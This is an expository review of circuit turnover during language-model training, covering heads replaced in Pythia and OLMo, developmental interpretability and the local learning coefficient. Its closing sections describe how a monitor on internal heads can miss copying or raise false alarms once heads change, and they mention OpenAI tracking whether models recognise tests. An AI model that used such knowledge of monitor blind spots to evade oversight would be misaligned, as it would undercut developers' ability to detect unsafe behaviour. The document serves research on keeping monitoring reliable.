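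Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through about 4 trillion tokens of training, but they asked whether a model uses the same components for different examples of a task. For each example $i$, they took the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores as its circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains every component that appears in at least a share $P$ of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

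$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

OLMo-2-1B has 272 heads and MLPs, so each example's circuit has about 27 components. With $P$ at 95 per cent, a reuse of 50 per cent means that about half of those components appear in nearly every example's circuit.

Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent depending on the task. It fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was between 19 and 26 per cent on the task with the two names and lower on the others. A circuit averaged over many examples therefore describes a single example less well later in training. However, accuracy was near chance on several tasks for most of this time, so some circuits may not reflect a way of solving the task.

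The measure doesn't show whether components persist, because two checkpoints could have the same reuse with entirely different components, and reuse could fall while a small core stayed in place. A separate result gives more direct evidence. During the main stage of training, removing a larger circuit for the name task, built from the top 30 per cent of components, made OLMo-2-1B lose 50 to 70 per cent of its accuracy beyond the loss from removing random components. After a short final stage on curated data, this extra loss was only 9 to 13 per cent. Pythia's training had no such stage, so its stable ratios are weak evidence about models that finish training on different data.

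### Subject-verb agreement in eleven training runs

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines one task more closely and in more training runs, using Pythia 1B and ten versions of Pythia 410M. Each version was trained from a different random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The model has to choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". It gets credit only if it is right on both sentences of a pair.

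Every model scored below 2 per cent at step 512. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9 per cent, and Pythia 1B scored 99.0. The models therefore learned agreement within the first 2 per cent of training. By the end of training, the median had fallen slightly to 91.7 per cent, and Pythia 1B's score to 94.8.

To find the responsible components, Yao and colleagues used two measures built on the agreement gap $G$, the average log of how much more probable one verb is than the other. Call one sentence of a pair the base sentence $b$ and the other the source sentence $s$. The gap always compares the verb that fits the base sentence with the verb that fits the source sentence, so it should be positive on $b$ and negative on $s$. For a component or group of components $C$,

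$$
\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad
\mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}
$$

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the researchers replace the component's output with its average. Sufficiency tests whether the component can reverse the model's choice of verb. The researchers run the model on the base sentence but replace the component's output with the one it produces on the source sentence. The score is 100 per cent if this replacement changes the choice of verb as much as changing the subject would.

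In the finished Pythia 1B, the gap is 3.48 on base sentences, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Averaging the output of L13·H7 reduces the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48, or 67 per cent. Swapping in the head's output from the source sentence moves the gap to −1.25. Since the source sentences have a gap of −3.48, the head's sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 68 per cent.

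L13·H7 played almost no role when the model first learned agreement. The table gives the lower of the two measures, in per cent, for three heads in Pythia 1B.

| Step | L15·H7 | L15·H2 | L13·H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

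None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. The most important head stayed the same in four of the ten smaller models, but changed in the other six and in Pythia 1B.

### The neurons that persist

The MLP neurons changed less than the heads. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position by their estimated support for the right verb, then counted how many of the top-ranked neurons they needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50 per cent. In Pythia 1B, this number fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. It then rose to 41 and ended at 31. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 had been in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still there at the end.

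Most of the neurons stayed while the heads that carried their signal changed. Blocking one head at a time showed that many neurons first acted on the verb mainly through L15·H7 and later mainly through L13·H7. In the smaller models, a median of 85 per cent of each run's smallest set of neurons was present at every checkpoint tested from step 8,000 onwards.

These figures show that a core of the circuit persists. They give the share of the *smaller* set that also belongs to the other set, so they don't count neurons that drop out as the circuit shrinks. In Pythia 1B, 70 of the 83 neurons in the circuit at step 5,000 were already in it at step 2,000, but the earlier circuit had about 555 neurons, so the Jaccard overlap is only about 0.12. A list of the circuit's neurons at step 2,000 would have included most of the later ones, along with hundreds that were no longer in the circuit by step 5,000.

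Even the core did not always survive. Two of the smaller models had sudden spikes in their training loss. One lost much of its ability at agreement and had to relearn it, and only one of the 35 neurons in its set at step 50,000 was in the final set. The other kept its accuracy even though none of its 12 neurons from step 50,000 were among the 30 in the final set.

By the end of training, Pythia 1B's circuit was small. Yao and colleagues selected 18 neurons and one attention head, L13·H7, partly by hand. Ten of the neurons respond to plural subjects, and the other eight raise or lower the logits of particular verb forms at the end. Together, the 19 components had a necessity of 78 per cent and a sufficiency of 83 per cent, and they worked nearly as well on sentences from Wikipedia. But sufficiency fell to 42 per cent when an adverb such as "often" came before the verb.

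### Different training runs and different checkpoints

The ten seeds also show that variation between runs is distinct from change within a run. Four runs kept their leading head, but that head was in a different layer in each (22, 19, 20 and 17). Heads could also change throughout training in every run and still end up in similar places.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-style models with two to 12 layers vary between training runs. They trained each of the smaller designs 50 times and the 12-layer designs five times. For each head in one model, they found the head in the same layer of another model with the most similar attention pattern, measured by cosine similarity over a set of prompts. A head's stability is its average similarity to its best matches in the other models.

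In one eight-layer design, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the hardest to match, and longer prompts made matching harder. Deeper models became more stable when Bali and colleagues switched to AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and the switch hardly affected how well the models predicted text.

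Their results mean that a finding about a middle-layer head in one training run may not carry over to another run of the same design. Bali and colleagues compared only finished models, so their results don't indicate how long the finding will hold within the original run. Their measure could be used to study this by comparing two checkpoints from that run instead of two models, but like selectivity, it shows only where a head attends.

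The residual stream was more stable between runs than the heads, which may be why the models behave alike. But the measure Bali and colleagues used ignores rotations, so two models can score as identical even if they store the same information along different directions. A direction that someone monitors in one model's residual stream therefore may not carry the same information in another's.

### Self-repair as an explanation

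When a researcher removes a head, later parts of the network sometimes partly compensate without any change to the weights, which is called self-repair. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance steady while heads change, but they did not test this.

If a later head can already compensate for L4·H6, the loss rises only slightly when L4·H6 drifts away from its role. Training then has little pressure to restore L4·H6 and can strengthen the substitute instead. The main successor head could have changed from L5·H9 to L11·H0 in this way, because layer 11 comes after layer 5 and can respond to its output.

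Self-repair can't explain how the replacement took over in Pythia 1B. Information flows only from lower layers to higher ones, so L13·H7 could not have responded to a weaker signal from L15·H7. The same is true of four of the six smaller models that changed their leading head for agreement. The new head was in an earlier layer in three of them and in the same layer in the fourth. In the other two models, it was in a later layer.

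Ordinary redundancy fits these cases better. In Pythia 1B, both heads carried the subject's number for thousands of steps. As L13·H7 grew stronger, the model depended less on L15·H7, which could then fade with little effect on performance. Redundancy explains the steady behaviour but not why training favoured L13·H7. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit is a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one, but they leave this for others to test.

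Self-repair also affects the measurements. Yao and colleagues let later components respond when they replace a head's output with its average, so measured necessity can understate how much the head normally contributes. Tigges and colleagues' path patching prevents this compensation by holding the other heads at their original values while tracing one head's effect. To test the self-repair explanation directly, a researcher could ablate L4·H6 shortly before it stops acting as a name-mover head. If the heads that compensate immediately are the ones that later take over, self-repair probably helped determine which heads replaced it.

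### When the algorithm is enough

An analysis of the algorithm can still help explain or predict behaviour after the heads have changed. The account of the name circuit implies that a Pythia model should struggle when both names occur twice, because repetition then no longer distinguishes one from the other. This prediction does not depend on whether L4·H6 or another head copies the name. Researchers can also use the account to decide what to look for at a new checkpoint or in a larger model.

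Anyone who wants to intervene on a model or monitor its internals has to know which heads currently carry out the behaviour. At step 2,000, L15·H7 in Pythia 1B was the main carrier of the subject's number, but by the end of training it scored 3.9 per cent. A monitor on that head would have stopped working, and so would ablating it to disrupt agreement. An audit that relied on the old list of heads would have the same problem, even if its description of the algorithm were still correct. A monitor on the 21 neurons from step 18,000 would have lasted better, but this isn't guaranteed, because in one run all the neurons were replaced.

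Whether the algorithm stays "the same" also depends on how detailed the description is. At every checkpoint after Pythia 1B learned agreement, it registered the subject's number, carried it to the end of the phrase and adjusted the verb. But L15·H7, the earlier head, read the number almost entirely from the subject itself. L13·H7 later read it from the preposition as well, and by the end of training the preposition had about half as much effect as the subject. The general description fits both heads, but an intervention that edited only the subject's position would miss part of the later signal.

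A general description can even miss a change of strategy. The small transformers trained on Omniglot stopped using in-context learning, but a ratio like the one Tigges and colleagues computed would have stayed high through that change if it had been applied only to the copying step in the second layer.

Tigges and colleagues could show that the name circuit's algorithm was stable because they searched for its heads again at every checkpoint. They did the slow reverse-engineering once, on the finished models, and then repeated a fixed set of tests. Someone who has analysed an early checkpoint can likewise treat their description as a hypothesis and rerun the tests on later checkpoints to find the current heads.

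## Developmental interpretability and the division of training into stages

Tigges and colleagues could repeat their tests at every checkpoint because they already knew which circuit to look for. Developmental interpretability is a research programme that tries to do without this knowledge. Its proponents hold that structure forms inside a network in stages, that these stages leave measurable traces in the geometry of the loss, and that the best way to understand a network is to follow how it forms. Induction heads were one of the programme's first test cases.

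### The argument from history

Naomi Saphra made a more general case for studying training in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. She objects to explaining a model from its final state alone, which she compares to biology before Darwin. For centuries, Europeans believed that a cuckoo honoured a bird by leaving an egg in its nest. Only the history of the cuckoo's behaviour shows that it exploits the host. Someone who finds a neat attention pattern in a finished model can likewise invent a plausible purpose for it.

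Saphra lists several ways training could produce a misleading pattern. The pattern could be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had a use. Some features might need others to exist first, and some might compete. Her essay relies mostly on analogy, but later work on induction provides examples. Three of Pythia 1B's early induction heads stopped contributing to induction, and the two strategies in the Omniglot transformers competed for the first layer.

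Saphra argues that ablating part of a finished model does not remove the need to study its training history, because such interventions often test only small changes to particular units, and because they put the model in unusual states where it may fail for unrelated reasons.

In an example from her own research, her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers from many random seeds, and the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The finished models couldn't show whether those in the worse cluster were stuck there or were on the way to the better one. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly fixed in it, while some others moved to the better cluster.

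Saphra proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model at several earlier checkpoints. She accepts that causal claims still need interventions and that simple claims, such as what a neuron responds to, may need no evidence from earlier checkpoints.

Timaeus, an AI safety organisation announced in October 2023, has the more ambitious aim of detecting important changes without first knowing what they are. Its researchers want to do this with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. In its first progress report, Timaeus said it was mainly uncertain whether the theory's central quantities could be estimated at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models.

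### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the complexity of a network's current solution. Counting the network's weights would overstate this complexity, because many weights can change without affecting the loss. The more ways the weights can change without affecting the loss, the more *degenerate* the solution is and the lower its LLC.

The formal definition uses volume. Let $w^*$ be a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss. Allow the loss to rise by at most $\epsilon$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights that stay within this limit. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of it, apart from a possible logarithmic factor:

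$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the allowed range is from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the volume is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the LLC is one half. If the loss is $w^4$, it is flatter near the minimum and the LLC is a quarter. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. If all $d$ weights of a model affect the loss quadratically, the LLC is $d/2$, so we can think of the LLC as half the number of effective parameters.

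Halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify the weights precisely enough to halve the excess loss.

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a transformer. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint and take many small steps that combine the gradient of the loss, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. If the solution is degenerate, the weights can wander without raising the loss much. The estimate is

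$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the procedure avoids high losses. If $n\beta$ is 25,000 and the average loss during the procedure is 0.002 above the checkpoint's loss, the estimate is 50.

The definition of the local learning coefficient (LLC) assumes that the network is at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The true LLC of a transformer is also unknown, so there is nothing to check the estimate against. Researchers in the programme trust comparisons between estimates more than the values themselves.

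### Five stages in a small language model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the LLC to divide the training of two small transformers into stages. One was a language model with two layers, no MLPs and about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from examples in its prompt.

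The researchers estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus, where the LLC briefly stopped changing relative to the logarithm of training time. Each plateau marked the boundary between two stages. They then searched for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage. The table shows what they found in the language model.

| Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
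|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns to predict the next token from the current one. |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens. |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two previous-token heads develop in the first layer, and the LLC falls. |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | The previous-token heads strengthen, two induction heads form in the second layer, and in-context learning appears. |
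| LM5 | from 17,000 | The researchers found no significant changes. |

The induction circuit began to form before LM3. During LM2, the heads that would later make it up started to write to and read from the same parts of the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues regard this as a foundation laid before the circuit had any measurable effect on the model's outputs.

The regression model is a clearer example of changes hidden by the loss curve, which would have suggested steady progress between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over that period, the model's predictions kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer fell to zero, and the LLC dropped sharply.

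The best evidence for the method is that it uses no information about induction heads, yet it identified a stage in which they formed. Training with other random seeds produced similar divisions. However, so much changes early in training that researchers will usually find some change in any interval they examine. Previous-token attention also increased across the boundary between LM3 and LM4, so the boundaries do not neatly separate one structure from the next.

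Hoogland and colleagues call their two models case studies and say future work should test for a causal link between the LLC and structure. A reader of Timaeus's launch announcement had raised a related concern about the term "phase transition". Some people use it for any S-shaped loss curve and others for a change of mechanism, which requires more evidence to show. "Stage" can be ambiguous in the same way.

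### Applying the measure to single heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) adapts the measure to parts of the same kind of two-layer model. The *weight-refined* LLC lets only one head's weights vary. The *data-refined* LLC measures the loss on a different set of texts, such as computer code. Combining the two gives an estimate of how much information a head contains about a particular kind of data.

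Grouping the heads by how their weight-refined local learning coefficients changed over training produced groups that matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads with simple functions, such as induction or bracket matching, tended to finish training with low coefficients. Those with high coefficients had memorised many *multigrams*, which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent.

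The model's two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary training data, but one had a much higher LLC on code, which suggested that it had specialised. Ablation supported this, since the predictions that worsened most when that head was removed tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

The study also found that heads changed roles during training. At step 8,500, the heads that would end up as previous-token and induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams. In larger models, some heads that learn induction later move on to other roles.

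Other first-layer heads memorised simple multigrams until around the end of LM3, then began to support heads in the second layer. Wang and colleagues measured the first-layer heads' data-refined LLCs using text predictions from a one-layer transformer, which can learn only the simpler patterns. These LLCs fell, which suggested that the heads were losing information about those patterns. Path patching then showed that a second-layer head that matched nested brackets had come to depend on these first-layer heads.

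Hoogland and colleagues had described LM4 mainly as the stage in which the induction circuit forms, and had found nothing significant in LM5. The refined measure revealed another reorganisation that began around the start of LM4 and continued afterwards. It indicated where and when to look, but the researchers still needed ablation and patching to find out what had changed.

### How a simple solution can come first

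The LLC also appears in an explanation of why one solution might replace another. In Bayesian inference, each region of possible weights has a posterior probability, which depends on the data seen so far. The *free energy* of a region is the negative logarithm of its share of that probability, up to a constant common to all regions. The region with the lowest free energy therefore has the highest probability. Watanabe showed that, for a large number of samples $n$, the free energy around a solution with loss $L$ and LLC $\lambda$ is approximately

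$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The first term penalises inaccurate solutions and the second penalises complex ones. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, accuracy matters more as data accumulates. Suppose one solution is simple and the other is more accurate but more complex, with a loss gap of $\Delta L$ and an LLC gap of $\Delta\lambda$. The more complex solution becomes more probable when

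$$n\,\Delta L > \Delta\lambda \log n$$

For example, if the loss gap is 0.001 and the LLC gap is 50, the condition becomes $n/\log n > 50{,}000$ (using natural logarithms), so the switch happens near $n = 670{,}000$.

| Samples | Penalty for higher loss, $0.001n$ | Penalty for higher complexity, $50\log n$ | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | simple |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | about equal |
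| 700,000 | 700 | 673 | complex |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | complex |

The change is abrupt because these penalties are on a logarithmic scale. At 700,000 samples, the difference of 27 already makes the complex solution more than 500 billion times as probable as the simple one. If the loss gap were half as large, the switch would come near 1.42 million samples.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using a small transformer that loses a general ability. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples, each a list of eight numbers and an output. The output was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights defined the task, and the model had to infer them from the earlier examples. During training, the tasks were drawn from a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

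The model could use ridge regression, which estimates the weights from the prompt and works for new tasks. It could instead memorise the $M$ training tasks and average them, favouring those that best fit the examples. Averaging is the most accurate method on the training tasks but performs worse on new ones.

The models trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising method, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. The models trained on 16 to 128 tasks first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, so their accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell.

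Free energy can explain this pattern. With very few tasks, the memorising solution is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the model can learn it directly. As $M$ grows, the memorising solution becomes more complex and its accuracy advantage shrinks, so the model can learn ridge regression first. With enough tasks, training should end before the model switches to memorising.

The measurements mostly agreed. As $M$ increased, the loss gap narrowed and the LLC of the memorising models rose, passing that of the ridge models around where transience began. But the LLC of the memorising models stopped rising above 32 tasks, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that these models only partly implemented the ideal memorising method. They measured the LLC of ridge regression using models that had finished training near it, rather than a model passing through it on the way to memorising.

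The explanation also depends on a link between Bayesian inference and gradient training. The posterior is a distribution over all possible weights, while gradient training moves one set of weights along a path. The $n$ in the formula counts samples, not training steps, so the illustrative switch at 670,000 samples does not predict when a transformer would change strategy. Hoogland and colleagues cite work by Zhongtian Chen and others on small autoencoders, where both processes moved abruptly between solutions, but the link has not been proven in general.

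One result conflicts with the Bayesian account. The memorising method is always slightly more accurate on a finite set of tasks, so it should eventually replace ridge regression for any $M$. However, the transformers above the threshold kept using ridge regression throughout training. They may have had too little training or capacity, or they may have lost the flexibility to change. Alternatively, gradient training may not follow the Bayesian rule. Carroll and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

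### Other explanations for the switch

Wurgaft and colleagues also treat the change as a trade-off between loss and complexity in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, but measure complexity without examining the network. They wrote a program for each strategy and compressed its code and data, so a longer list of memorised tasks counted as more complex. The log odds of the memorising strategy over the general one after $N$ training steps are

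$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorising strategy's advantage in loss, and $\Delta K^\beta$ is shorthand for the difference between the two complexity penalties. The researchers fit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformer's predictions. The strategies are equally probable when

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

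If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio in brackets would make the switch come four times as late, whereas in Watanabe's formula, doubling the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap only slightly more than doubles $n$. Under the equation from Wurgaft and colleagues, a general strategy can therefore last very long when there are many tasks. They confirmed that the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two switches they observed departed from the prediction.

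Wurgaft and colleagues' model makes more precise predictions than that of Carroll and colleagues, who could predict only the general direction of the trade-off. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their model on linear regression, classification and guessing the mix of balls in an urn, and it explained 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' outputs on regression. But they measure the complexity of an idealised program and assume that this has a simple relationship with how hard the program is for a transformer to implement. Neither their measure nor their equation identifies which components will change.

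Park et al. studied a two-layer transformer that predicts sequences generated by a fixed set of random processes, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Park et al. describe the model's output as a mixture of four algorithms. Two retrieve the most similar processes from training, and two infer the probabilities from the prompt alone. One algorithm of each type uses the frequencies of single symbols, and the other uses those of pairs.

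With a moderately large set of training processes, the model came to rely mainly on inference from pairs, then slowly shifted to retrieval from pairs, which performed better on those processes. The training loss fell smoothly throughout. Park et al. worked out the mixture of algorithms at each checkpoint using only the training processes, and this mixture also predicted how well the model would do on new ones. Changing how the model encoded positions changed the order in which the algorithms appeared, so the sequence of stages is not necessarily fixed even for a single task.

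The slow transition also differs from the abrupt one in the free-energy illustration. When two strategies both contribute at a checkpoint, a mixture can represent this, but assigning the checkpoint to one stage can hide it. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes to be more gradual in larger models.

Carroll and colleagues summarise another explanation, proposed by Nguyen and Reddy, in which transformers acquire in-context learning faster than in-weights learning, and regularising the induction mechanism can later favour in-weights learning. Bryan Chan and others suggest that in-context learning is more accurate for rare classes until the model has seen enough examples of them to do better from memory. In Singh and colleagues' coopetition account, the two strategies also share parts, so learning one can help the model learn the other.

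These accounts largely agree that the final strategy wins because it performs better on the training data, but they disagree about why another strategy comes first. The earlier strategy could be simpler, faster to learn or easier to build from parts the network already has, and these properties may often go together. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, transplanting a second layer let the network acquire in-context learning much faster, which is direct evidence that existing parts matter. A free-energy comparison of two complete solutions does not include the route between them, so it would not predict this speedup on its own.

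Model size is a further reason for caution, because its effect differs between experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider MLPs favoured memorising, and Park et al. found that a model with vectors four times as long needed 16 times as many processes before inference from pairs appeared. In the Omniglot experiments, greater width favoured in-context learning instead, and a general theory would have to explain both results.

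### What turnover means for stages

Dividing training into stages is easiest to defend when a stage refers to a function. LM4 is the period in which the small language model acquired induction, and this would still be true if other heads later took over. Induction also appeared early in Pythia 1B and OLMoE, but most of the first heads were no longer in the circuit by the end of training. We therefore can't infer how long the original heads will last from when induction appeared.

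The LLC of a whole model can fail to reveal such a replacement. Swapping all the weights of two attention heads in the same layer leaves a transformer's output unchanged, because the layer adds their outputs. A solution in which the first head does induction and the second acts as a sink therefore has the same loss and LLC as the solution with the roles reversed. The free-energy formula does not predict a move from one to the other, and comparing loss and LLC at checkpoints before and after the change would not reveal it. The LLC might rise temporarily if both heads did induction during the transition, but the rise could be too small to detect among hundreds of other components.

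Hoogland and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expected only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus. For smaller changes, researchers in the programme use the refined LLC, which can track each head individually. In the two-layer model, it helped them find heads that had changed their role.

Stages can also remove structure. The LLC fell while the previous-token heads were forming in LM3, and for much longer in the regression model. This is consistent with the theory, because a model can lower its free energy by becoming simpler at the same loss. But the usual account of the theory describes moves towards more complex solutions, and Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation of these simplifications an open problem.

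Losing a redundant induction head could be one such simplification. If so, the refined LLC of L5·H7 in Pythia 1B should have fallen as the head became a sink. If the head had instead started to encode which task a prompt demonstrates, its LLC on few-shot prompts might have risen. Measuring the data-refined LLC on both repeated text and few-shot prompts would be the most informative, because the working induction heads that Wang and colleagues studied also had low LLCs, so a low value alone would not identify a sink.

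A sequence of stages describes training less well when the model's behavior reverses. If each of OLMo 3's swings between following the prompt and following memory counted as a stage, the term would describe fluctuations as well as development.

More recent work in the programme focuses on how components respond to particular data. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses a measure called susceptibility for this. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) defines it for a component $C$ and a token $y$ that follows the context $x$:

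$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is a quantity that describes the component, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, and $L$ is the overall loss. The covariance measures whether, as the weights vary around a checkpoint, $\phi_C$ changes together with the loss on that token, relative to the overall loss. Each token gets one number per component. Researchers can put these numbers in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each head, and look for patterns that link kinds of text to parts of the model. In an attention-only transformer with 3 million weights, this method linked repeated sequences to the induction circuit.

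*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibilities through training using UMAP, a method that places similar rows of data near each other on a flat map. A layered pattern corresponding to the induction circuit emerged on the maps during training. The maps also showed a previously unknown structure for counting spacing tokens, which the paper calls the "spacing fin". Development looked similar across random seeds.

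This similarity suggests that models organise their functions consistently, but it need not extend to individual heads. UMAP compares the distances between rows, which stay the same if we reorder the columns, so two heads could exchange their entire response patterns without changing the map. A researcher looking for turnover would also have to examine the columns.

*Patterning* (2026) describes the reverse problem, using training to shape a model's structure. It uses susceptibilities to connect data with structure, and it targets the LLC because, in the Bayesian theory, the posterior favours the simpler of two solutions with equal loss. If this works for induction, researchers could change the training data and test whether the LLC predicts which of two circuits survives. This would address the lack of causal evidence more directly than another set of matching curves.

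The work on whole-model stages and refined LLCs described here used transformers with at most about 3 million weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* describes the earlier susceptibility results as applying to very small language models. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled key techniques to models with billions of parameters and no longer had its main concerns about feasibility. Pythia 1B would be a suitable test case because its checkpoints are public and Xu has already identified heads that stayed, joined and left. If refined LLCs or susceptibilities picked out the same heads without using the induction test, they would have detected turnover that researchers had not specified in advance.

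## An interpretability audit made at one checkpoint

Suppose a developer worries that a language model will copy confidential text from its prompt into its answers. Partway through pretraining, an interpretability team screens the model's heads on random tokens, finds five that behave like induction heads and temporarily removes them. Copying drops sharply, so the team reports that these five heads do the copying. The developer finishes pretraining, fine-tunes the model on example conversations and then applies reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The developer releases the model with a monitor that reads the five heads, although nobody has examined them since the audit.

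### What the developer takes for granted

Each step of a checkpoint audit like this one relies on a different assumption. Some of these assumptions can be false from the start, and others become false when a head is replaced, takes on a new function, becomes part of two strategies or stops functioning.

| Step | Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The team screens heads by where they attend | Every head that matters shows the expected pattern | A head contributes in another way, like the duplicate-token heads in OLMoE |
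| The team ablates the heads that pass | Removing other heads would do less damage | Removing any heads from those layers does similar damage |
| The developer keeps the list after more training | The same heads still do the copying | Replacement or retirement |
| The monitor reads the heads | Activity in them still means copying from the prompt | A new job, or sharing between two strategies |
| The developer removes the heads to prevent copying | No other heads copy, and these heads do nothing else | Replacement, a new job or sharing |
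| The developer keeps the description of the algorithm | The model still copies by the same steps | A second strategy takes over, or a head's new job brings in another mechanism |

If other heads take over copying while the five monitored heads attend to the first token, the monitor raises no alarm when the model copies. If one of the five takes on a different function, the monitor can raise false alarms, because the head is active for reasons unrelated to copying. If that head now encodes which task a prompt demonstrates, removing it to prevent leaks would also damage few-shot learning.

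Heads shared between strategies are harder to notice. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer transformer, a monitor on the second-layer heads would have shown the same activity on ordinary sequences before and after the model changed strategy.

The finding can also be too narrow even if no head changes. Llama 2 could still paraphrase after Feucht and colleagues removed its token-level induction heads, so the same edit here might stop the model from leaking text verbatim but not from revealing the same information in other words.

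The team should report its description of the algorithm separately from its list of heads, because the developer has to check them in different ways. The developer can test the description by prompting any later version of the model, without looking inside it. For example, if the model copies by matching the current token with an earlier one, it should copy less when a synonym replaces the earlier token. A failed test means the description is out of date, although a successful one doesn't prove it is right.

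The developer cannot derive such predictions from a list of heads. Even if the algorithm persists after the heads implementing it change, as it seemed to in Tigges and colleagues' study, the developer can check the list only by examining the model again.

### What OpenAI asks for during training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk backed by evidence, as in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI describes this standard as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover RL training but not deployment. The guidelines also advise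 developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set blocking thresholds for this.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI also evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions ("monitorability"). Measuring this more than once avoids the main weakness of an audit made at one checkpoint, but the result does not show whether a particular internal component still performs its function.

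OpenAI also uses activation probes, which are the first layer of its monitoring of all frontier RL runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. RL changes the weights that produce the activations a probe reads, so the developer has to refit a probe fitted before the run if it stops working on a later version of the model.

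Outside researchers will also examine OpenAI's models during training. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. These groups can access model checkpoints if their evaluations need it. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. An assessor with access to several checkpoints can test whether a finding from an early one still holds in later ones.

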